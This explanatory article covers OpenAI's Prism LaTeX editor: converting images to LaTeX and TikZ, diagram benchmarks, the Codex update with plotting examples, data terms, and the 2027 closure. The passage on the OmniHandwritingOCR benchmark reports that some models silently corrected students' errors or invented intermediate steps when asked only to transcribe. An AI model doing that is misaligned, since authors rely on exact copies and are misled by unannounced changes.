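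OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how Prism converts pictures. GPT-5.2 accepts images as well as text, so the process goes roughly like this:

| Step | Handwritten equation | Whiteboard diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The author adds a photograph of the formula | The author adds a photograph of the board |
| Find the symbols | The model identifies letters, digits and signs | The model identifies objects, lines and labels |
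| Work out the layout | It decides which symbols are raised, lowered or part of a fraction | It decides what each line connects and which way each arrow points |
| Write the code | LaTeX formula | TikZ commands |
| Compile | The formula appears in the PDF | The drawing appears in the PDF |
| Compare | The author checks every symbol against the photograph | The author checks every object, arrow and label |

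Suppose the author has written down the formula for the mean of *n* measurements. The correct LaTeX is:

```latex
\[ \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \]
```

This adds up all the measurements, from the first to the *n*th, and divides the total by *n*. If the model reads the last *i* as a 1, it writes `x_1` instead of `x_i`. The formula then adds the first measurement *n* times and divides by *n*, so the "mean" always equals the first measurement. Both versions compile and look almost the same on the page.

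*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Qwen3-VL for Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (2026) gives an example of a misread formula. The handwritten original was 9 × 9 + 13 × 13 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 243, and a model trained to read handwritten maths took the second 3 in the brackets for a 7. The writer could catch this mistake by doing the sum, because the left side now comes to 239. Most formulas in a paper contain letters instead of numbers and can't be checked so quickly.

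In February 2026, HKUST Library gave Prism a screenshot of several equations. Prism converted them correctly and preserved differences in notation, such as bold letters for some vectors and arrows over others. The library also asked Prism to put the converted equations next to the original image in the PDF. Other authors can do the same to make the comparison easier, then delete the image.

The library's test with handwritten chemical equations was different because the library had asked Prism to check the equations as well as convert them, so Prism was right to balance them. An author who asks only for a conversion needs an exact copy, including any mistakes, and can decide afterwards what to correct. A model that changes an unusual but correct formula without telling the author may replace a new result with a familiar one.

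*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 systems on about 77,600 images of handwriting, many of them from students' mathematics answers. The reference transcriptions kept the students' mistakes, but some models corrected them, invented plausible intermediate steps or left out symbols that were hard to read. Long derivations were also much harder than short ones. The best system overall, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 80 out of 100 for similarity to the reference transcriptions on the easy multi-line samples, which averaged about four lines, but 51 on the hard ones, which averaged 13.

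These scores are a poor guide to Prism's accuracy. The only OpenAI model tested was GPT-4o, which is much older than GPT-5.2, and Guo and colleagues had removed many images that were easy for another model. But the results do suggest that long derivations are better converted a few lines at a time.

### Anand's test

Two days after Prism's launch, S. Anand uploaded an image of part of a paper and asked Prism to convert it to LaTeX. Prism did so, but with errors that Anand called "too many to list" in a blog post of 29 January 2026, *OpenAI Prism for LaTeX*. Anand thought the conversion was useful for experimenting but not for publishing, and still considered Prism a boon for people who write LaTeX.

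The post includes the image and the output but no count or classification of the errors. It describes a single test, and HKUST Library got a much better result from its screenshot of equations a month later. This may be because the library's image contained less to convert, since a passage from a paper can combine prose, formulas, headings and references. An author who wants to reuse a published passage can often download the paper's LaTeX source from arXiv instead of converting an image.

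### Redrawing a diagram in TikZ

Drawing with TikZ by hand is slow, as Engadget noted in its launch report, because the author has to describe every line and label in code. In their launch-day podcast interview, Weil and Powell showed how Prism could write this code from a photograph. According to the episode notes on StationLM's *Get every episode of Latent Space*, Prism turned a commutative diagram on a whiteboard into TikZ code.

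A commutative diagram shows mathematical operations as arrows, and different routes between the same two points must give the same result. For example, let *f* double a number and *g* add 1. Starting from 5, *f* gives 10 and *g* then gives 11. A third operation, *h*, goes directly from 5 to 11 by doubling the number and adding 1 in a single step. This code draws the three arrows:

```latex
\begin{tikzpicture}
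  \node (A) at (0,2) {$A$};
  \node (B) at (3,2) {$B$};
  \node (C) at (3,0) {$C$};
  \draw[->] (A) -- node[above] {$f$} (B);
  \draw[->] (B) -- node[right] {$g$} (C);
  \draw[->] (A) -- node[below left] {$h$} (C);
\end{tikzpicture}
```

The `\node` lines place the letters A, B and C at the given coordinates. The `\draw` lines connect them with arrows and add the labels. The preamble also needs `\usepackage{tikz}`.

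Now suppose the model misreads the arrowhead on *g* and writes this line instead:

```latex
  \draw[->] (C) -- node[right] {$g$} (B);
```

The drawing compiles and has the same letters, labels and lines, but *g* now leads from C to B. The arrows no longer lead from A through B to C, so the diagram contradicts the text. To find the mistake, the author has to check each arrow against the whiteboard.

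An AI image generator could also draw the diagram, but it would give the author a picture instead of code. With TikZ, the author can reverse the arrow with one small edit, and the labels use the same font as the paper. TikZ may also be more accurate. *Text to Automata Diagrams* (2026) compared the two methods using written descriptions of circle-and-arrow diagrams that students had drawn by hand. The TikZ versions scored 4.65 on average, and the generated images scored 3.6.

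### Drawings that compile but are wrong

Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *Diagram-MMU*, because they designed their test with Prism's diagram conversion in mind and included GPT-5.2. They asked 12 models to recreate diagrams in TikZ, using a collection of 3,744 that included charts, circuits and chemical structures, and compared the elements of each new drawing with those of the original. GPT-5.2 averaged 51 out of 100 on a scale that penalises both missing and extra elements. It scored between 62 and 71 for the elements' types, text and colours, but only 8 for their positions.

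The low score for position matters more for charts than for commutative diagrams. Moving a point down on a chart changes its value, but moving C further down in the commutative diagram doesn't change the meaning as long as the arrows still connect the right letters. Bo and colleagues found that the models did better with several attempts and that most of the gain came from the second, so an author who gets a poor drawing can reasonably ask for another before repairing the first by hand.

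Other tests measured how often code that worked also produced the right drawing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriGeoBench*, gave models geometry figures from Chinese school exams and had people judge the results. *MathVis* (2026) tested drawing from a written description instead of a picture:

| Model | Starting point | Compiled or passed technical checks | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
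| GPT-5.4 | Picture | 95.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture | 96.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written description | 94.4% | About 31% |

More than half of the GPT-5.4 drawings that compiled were therefore wrong. The much newer GPT-6 Astra scored lower, but its task was different and the marking was strict, so the lower score doesn't mean OpenAI's models got worse. GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the 16 models in *MathVis*.

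Charts may be easier when the model can write Python instead of TikZ. In *Vision2Code*, Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) had models recreate 539 images with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. GPT-5.4 scored 4.60 out of 5 on one set of charts, 3.83 on chemistry and 1.30 on three-dimensional scenes. In *Diagram-MMU*, however, charts were the hardest type after three-dimensional shapes. The scoring could also explain the difference, since *Vision2Code* used an AI judge to compare the finished images, while *Diagram-MMU* counted small elements such as the numbers along an axis.

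In *HistGramBench*, Tran, He and colleagues (2026) checked redrawn geometry diagrams by listing facts that a reader would take from the originals, such as "point C lies on the circle", and testing whether each was still true in the new drawing. They ignored differences in size and exact position. Authors can check Prism's diagrams the same way. For the commutative diagram, the list has only three facts: *f* goes from A to B, *g* from B to C, and *h* from A to C. An author can write this list from the whiteboard before looking at Prism's version.

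In that test, the best of six low-cost models recovered about three fifths of the facts. Most of the losses came from code that produced no drawing, which software can detect automatically.

### The Codex update

On 4 March 2026, OpenAI added Codex CLI, the command-line version of its coding agent, to Prism. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* (2026), users could now run code, analyse data and generate figures without leaving Prism. OpenAI made the update available to Free, Go, Plus and Pro users worldwide.

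At launch, the assistant could write a plotting script, but OpenAI hadn't offered a way to run it. The author would have had to run the script elsewhere and upload the graph. With Codex, Prism could do this in a loop:

1. Codex writes or edits the code for a figure and runs it.
2. It compiles the paper with the new figure.
3. It inspects the output for problems, such as an error message or a missing image.
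4. It revises the code and compiles the paper again.

Neowin reported that Codex could open project files directly and keep a session going through a long task. Codex condensed earlier parts of the session so that the model could keep track. These features suited papers with many files, where a change to the data might affect several figures.

The loop should prevent many of the failures in *HistGramBench*, because an agent can see that a drawing hasn't compiled and try again. It is less reliable for the reversed arrow, because Codex would have to compare the finished drawing with the photograph and could misread the arrowhead again. OpenAI didn't publish data on how often the loop found either kind of mistake.

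### From four rows of data to a plot

Suppose a student times how long a sugar cube takes to dissolve in water, with two runs at each temperature. The file sugar.csv contains these results:

| Temperature (°C) | Run 1 (seconds) | Run 2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | 60 |
| 30 | 41 | 43 |
| 40 | 29 | 31 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 |

The 0 in the last row means that the second run failed. The student asks Prism to plot the mean time at each temperature, and Codex could write and run a Python script like this:

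```python
import pandas as pd
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

data = pd.read_csv("sugar.csv",
                   names=["temp", "run1", "run2"], header=0)
runs = data[["run1", "run2"]].replace(0, float("nan"))
data["mean"] = runs.mean(axis=1)

plt.plot(data["temp"], data["mean"], "o-")
plt.xlabel("Water temperature (°C)")
plt.ylabel("Mean time to dissolve (s)")
plt.savefig("sugar.pdf")
```

The `replace` command marks the 0 as a missing value, and the next line averages only the remaining times. The means are 62, 42, 30 and 20 seconds. Codex can then place sugar.pdf in the paper with the same kind of figure code as for the reactor photograph, write a caption and compile.

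If the script leaves out `replace`, it averages 20 and 0 and plots 10 seconds for the hottest water. The line still falls from left to right, as the student would expect, and neither Python nor LaTeX reports an error. Codex cannot determine what the 0 means unless the student explains it or the file includes an explanation.

The student should therefore start by comparing the data file with the lab notes and looking for blanks, zeros, wrong units and duplicate rows. The student should then check which columns the script uses, how it treats missing values and whether it drops any rows. Working out one point by hand can also help. For 30 °C, (41 + 43) / 2 is 42, so the second point should be at 42.

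The caption needs the same care. "Each point is the mean of two runs" is false at 50 °C, where only one run succeeded. "The time roughly halves with every 20-degree rise" fits the correct points, which fall from 62 to 30 and from 42 to 20. But four temperatures from one small experiment don't show that the pattern continues at 70 °C.

A precise request makes some of these mistakes less likely. *Can Codex Handle Real-World Data Analysis?*, a test of Codex outside Prism, found that Codex did relatively well when the task stated what to analyse, how to group the data and which statistic to use. Codex scored 9 out of 10 on one such group of biology tasks. The student could ask Prism to "plot the mean of the successful runs against temperature, and treat 0 as a failed run".

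LaTeX can also draw this graph without Python. With the pgfplots package, which builds on TikZ, the author lists the points in the source:

```latex
\begin{tikzpicture}
  \begin{axis}[xlabel={Water temperature ($^\circ$C)},
               ylabel={Mean time to dissolve (s)}]
    \addplot coordinates {(20,62) (30,42) (40,30) (50,20)};
  \end{axis}
\end{tikzpicture}
```

Prism's launch version could write code like this, but the author or the language model had to calculate the means first. This is easy for four rows of data but impractical for 40,000, so the ability to run code matters most for large datasets. For small graphs, an advantage of pgfplots is that co-authors can see every plotted value in the source.

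If an author has the data, uploading the file is better than uploading a screenshot of an old graph, because the model has to estimate each value in a screenshot from the height of a point and may misread 42 as 40.

Whichever method the author uses, the data file and the script belong in the project with the finished graph, so that a co-author can correct a value and rerun the analysis. Authors who export a project before Prism closes should check that the .zip file contains all three files.

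## Free accounts, planned paid tiers and the closure

Neither the Codex update nor anything else in Prism cost its users money. In its launch post of 27 January 2026, OpenAI made this offer:

| Part of the offer | Terms at launch |
|---|---|
| Price | Free, with no subscription |
| Who could use it | Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account |
| Projects | Unlimited |
| Collaborators | Unlimited, with no charge per person |
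| Access for Business, Enterprise and Education plans | "Soon" |
| More powerful AI features | Through paid ChatGPT plans "over time" |

Only the last row involves payment. The editor was free to use for writing, compiling and sharing papers, and OpenAI announced no separate Prism subscription. People who paid for ChatGPT would eventually get better AI in the editor, but OpenAI didn't name the features, the plans that would include them or a starting date. It also didn't promise to keep the editor free for any length of time.

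Overleaf makes its money from its editor. Its Standard plan cost $199 a year, mainly for features that Prism offered for free, such as room for more co-authors.

OpenAI also provided the AI assistant for free, although it was the expensive part of Prism and used a reasoning model for every request. Prism may have persuaded some researchers to subscribe to ChatGPT, but it is unclear how many.

If a research group had let its Overleaf Standard plan lapse on launch day and moved to Prism, it would have saved one annual payment before Prism's closure forced it to move again.

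### Who could not use Prism

According to its help page, OpenAI offered Prism only to people with a Free, Go, Plus or Pro account who had never belonged to a Business or Enterprise workspace, the shared area in which an organisation manages its staff's ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's launch post was inconsistent about this. It first offered Prism to people with a personal account, then, too broadly, to "anyone with a ChatGPT account".

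The rule about past membership excluded people whom the launch post seemed to welcome. For example, a doctoral student who spent a summer at a drug company and was added to its Enterprise workspace would have been unable to use Prism after returning to university, even with a paid personal Plus account. A second account with another email address might have worked, but OpenAI didn't explain whether the rule applied to the account or to the person.

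ChatGPT's Education plan did not give universities access to Prism either. But the rule about past membership mentioned only Business and Enterprise, so students and staff at these universities could apparently use Prism with a personal account.

OpenAI seems never to have opened Prism to organisations. It promised them access "soon" in January, and in June it was still promising access "in the near future" on its help page.

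The paid features don't seem to have arrived either. In March, OpenAI added Codex and GPT-5.3, which were obvious candidates for a paid tier, but gave them to free accounts too. It therefore seems never to have launched the paid tiers, which it had mentioned in one sentence of the launch post.

### Data terms and unpublished papers

Prism users were uploading work that nobody else had seen, so it mattered what OpenAI could do with it. These were the terms in May 2026:

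| Subject | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Training | Users controlled whether OpenAI used their data to improve its models |
| Logs | OpenAI kept logs "for a period" after each request, to improve the product |
| Zero data retention | Not in use |
| A mode without text storage or human review | On the list of requested features, with no date |
| Storage only in the European Union | On the list of requested features, with no date |

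Some organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can choose zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep the text of a request after answering it.

If an author turned off training and asked the assistant to shorten a paragraph about an unpublished result, OpenAI was not supposed to train a model on that paragraph, but it still kept a log of the request. OpenAI didn't specify how long it kept the log, how much of the paper the log contained, or whether deleting the project also deleted the log. Without a mode that excluded human review, the author couldn't rule out that an employee would read the text, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

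Each user chose whether OpenAI could train on their data, but OpenAI's help page didn't explain what happened to a shared project if one co-author left training on and the rest turned it off. The safest course was for every co-author to turn it off.

The risk was small for many papers. A physicist who planned to post a paper on arXiv the following week would have shown it to OpenAI only a few days early. The risk was greater for a chemist who had not yet filed a patent application, or a researcher who had signed a confidentiality agreement with a company. They needed to check with their university or the company before uploading anything.

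The lack of European storage mattered most for data about people. If a hospital required patient records to stay in the European Union, its researchers couldn't upload them to Prism for Codex to plot. They could still make the graph on the hospital's computers and upload only the image, if it didn't identify anyone.

These gaps may also help explain why organisations never got access, since companies and universities often require such guarantees before they let staff use a service. OpenAI didn't give this as the reason, however.

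### Weil's departure and the move to Codex

Within two months of the launch, OpenAI was cutting back on projects outside its main business. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), published on 25 March, covered the decision to shut down the video app Sora ahead of an expected stock-market listing. It described OpenAI turning to business customers and AI agents under pressure from Anthropic, whose coding tools had impressed developers.

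Kevin Weil announced on 17 April that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Weil had discovered Crixet and promoted Prism to the press. He joined OpenAI in 2024 as chief product officer and later founded OpenAI for Science, the division that developed Prism. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, and Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business applications, announced their departures the same day.

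OpenAI split Weil's division among other teams. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Prism would become part of the Codex team. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*, citing The Information, added that Prism's staff would move too. It described the change as part of a plan to combine Prism, the web browser Atlas and other products in a single "super app".

Prism lost its main sponsor less than three months after launch but kept running. OpenAI was still updating the help page in May and advertising Prism's features in July. Users could have seen the move as good news, since Codex was already part of Prism and mattered more to OpenAI's business.

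The Atlas browser closed first. Vivek (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down and it has some homework left* that OpenAI would shut it down on August 9 and that users had to save their own bookmarks, tabs and browsing history before moving.

By 30 October, OpenAI had added a notice to Prism's launch post telling users that it would close on 1 January 2027 and that they should export their work. Prism will have been open for a little over eleven months. 窓の杜 reported the closure on 4 November, along with OpenAI's plan to delete Prism's data afterwards.

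### OpenAI's reason and the critics' reading

According to Quartz, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters in April that the company was moving the science division's work into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure.

OpenAI had described the division as "decentralised", which The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* called "a corporate euphemism for dismantlement". The article argued that OpenAI was closing exploratory projects, known inside the company as "side quests", because they did not contribute directly to its business with large organisations. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 on revenue of $25 billion.

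The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI can move researchers to other teams both because it thinks they will be more useful there and because it no longer wants to pay for a separate division. But the official reason explains the reorganisation better than it explains the closure, because the Codex team could have kept Prism open, as it did for several months.

The critics' explanation fits what is known of Prism's finances, since Prism was free and excluded the organisations whose business OpenAI most wanted. The evidence is indirect, though. The Next Web reported that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run and had fallen below 500,000 users, but had no such figures for Prism. A LaTeX editor probably cost far less to run than a video generator.

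OpenAI's plan for a super app may be another reason for the closure. After the March update, Prism and Codex could both edit source, run code and compile a paper. If OpenAI wanted fewer separate products, Prism was easier to give up because it was for researchers, while Codex was for programmers everywhere. This would also explain why OpenAI is directing Prism's users to Codex instead of just telling them to export their files.

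OpenAI was still developing AI for scientists when it broke up the division. It had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences and drug discovery, the day before Weil announced his departure.

### Saving papers before 1 January

OpenAI's help page describes exporting one project at a time, so someone with a dozen papers may have to repeat the steps for each. The deadline makes the order of the work important:

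1. Agree with co-authors on a date to stop editing. Otherwise two people may export different versions of the same paper.
2. Copy any comments that still matter into a separate file, because the export leaves them out.
3. Look through the version history. If an old draft contains something useful, restore and export that version too, then return to the current one. OpenAI doesn't mention past versions in its description of the export.
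4. Export the project, open the .zip file and check that it contains the source, bibliography file, images, data and scripts.
5. Compile the paper in another program while Prism is still open. If a figure is missing or a package behaves differently, the author can compare the result with the original.

Links to Prism projects will presumably stop working when the site closes, so authors who have sent one to a supervisor or put one in a job application should replace it with a PDF. It is safer to finish this in December, because 窓の杜 gave the closing date as 1 January in local time, which could leave authors in some countries with a few hours more or less than they expect.

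The deletion should remove projects that authors no longer want OpenAI to hold. It is unclear whether it also covers the logs.

### What Codex replaces

窓の杜 also reported that OpenAI had published a guide to moving from Prism to Codex. Prism's users don't need to buy a subscription to switch, since every ChatGPT plan includes Codex, according to OpenAI's *Codex manual*. That covers the organisational plans, such as ChatGPT Business, that OpenAI kept out of Prism. Researchers on those plans can therefore use Codex on a LaTeX paper, but not in Prism, which OpenAI had promised them.

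Codex CLI, the version of Codex that OpenAI added to Prism in March, normally runs in a terminal, a window in which the user types commands. An author can continue working on an exported paper by unpacking the .zip file, opening a terminal in the unpacked folder and starting Codex. Codex can compile and repair the paper there as it did in Prism, but the author has to open the PDF in another program. The author's computer also needs LaTeX installed to compile the paper, which Prism did not require.

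| Task | Prism | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Edit .tex and .bib files | Yes | Yes |
| Compile and repair errors | Yes, on OpenAI's servers | Yes, with LaTeX installed |
| Show the PDF beside the source | Yes | No |
| Let co-authors edit together and leave comments | Yes | No |
| Accounts | Personal only | Every ChatGPT plan |

Usage limits also differ. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI Combines ChatGPT and Codex Usage Limits* that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans from December. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT heavily for other work will then have less left for editing a paper.

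A Linux user complained about the change on OpenAI's forum, in *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*. The user liked Codex but relied on Prism to show the finished pages, and had learned that this function would come to the Codex desktop app, which wasn't available for Linux. Prism ran in a browser, so it worked on any system. The user argued that nearly everyone in scientific computing has access to a Linux machine, and asked OpenAI either to keep Prism or to build a version of Codex for scientific writing.

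The post includes a list, written by ChatGPT, of what Codex CLI lacks. One item is a shared workspace, which no setting will add. Co-authors can exchange changes through Git, but Git is harder to learn and doesn't show them one another's edits as they type. The missing PDF preview is easier to replace. On Linux, latexmk can recompile a paper whenever a file changes, and many PDF viewers then update automatically. The lack of "equation-aware editing" is a weak complaint, because a language model can read the equations in the source whether it runs in a browser or a terminal.

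The user also feared that the ability to write papers this way would be "lost for good" on Linux. That is an overstatement, since Overleaf also runs in a browser and has an AI assistant. But OpenAI will offer no direct replacement for Linux users who want its agent, the PDF and several co-authors in one free workspace. This is one person's complaint, but it follows from how Codex CLI works and also applies to people on other systems who prefer not to use a terminal.

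### Free ChatGPT for researchers

On 29 July, while Prism was still open, OpenAI announced another programme for scientists. It would give 100,000 academics free access to the company's best models, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that each participant would get a year of access roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month (about $2,400 a year), and could invite four collaborators from the same institution.

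By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people including collaborators. It put new applicants on a waitlist and held a lottery for the first 10,000 places. If every successful applicant brought four collaborators, those places would be enough for 2,000 groups, about 15% of those that had applied.

On 16 November, less than three weeks after the closing date appeared in Prism's launch post, OpenAI expanded the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it would award 50,000 grants, first come, first served, from 23 November. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so this round could reach 150,000 people. They get ChatGPT Plus, which is cheaper than the Pro-level access OpenAI offered in July.

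The November offer suggests that OpenAI was still interested in scientists. OpenAI's *Science* news page also lists a new science blog and a survey of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, from the same week. OpenAI was giving researchers its general products and no longer maintaining a separate one for them.

The programme has one clear advantage over Prism for unpublished work, because OpenAI doesn't train its models on participants' data by default. Prism users could control whether their data was used for training, but the help page didn't state the default.

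Prism was easier to join for those whom OpenAI admitted, because they only had to sign in, while the programme requires an application and proof of eligibility. The programme also has a limited number of places, and a group of five needs more than one grant to cover everyone. Even with enough grants, the group still needs somewhere else to edit its paper together.
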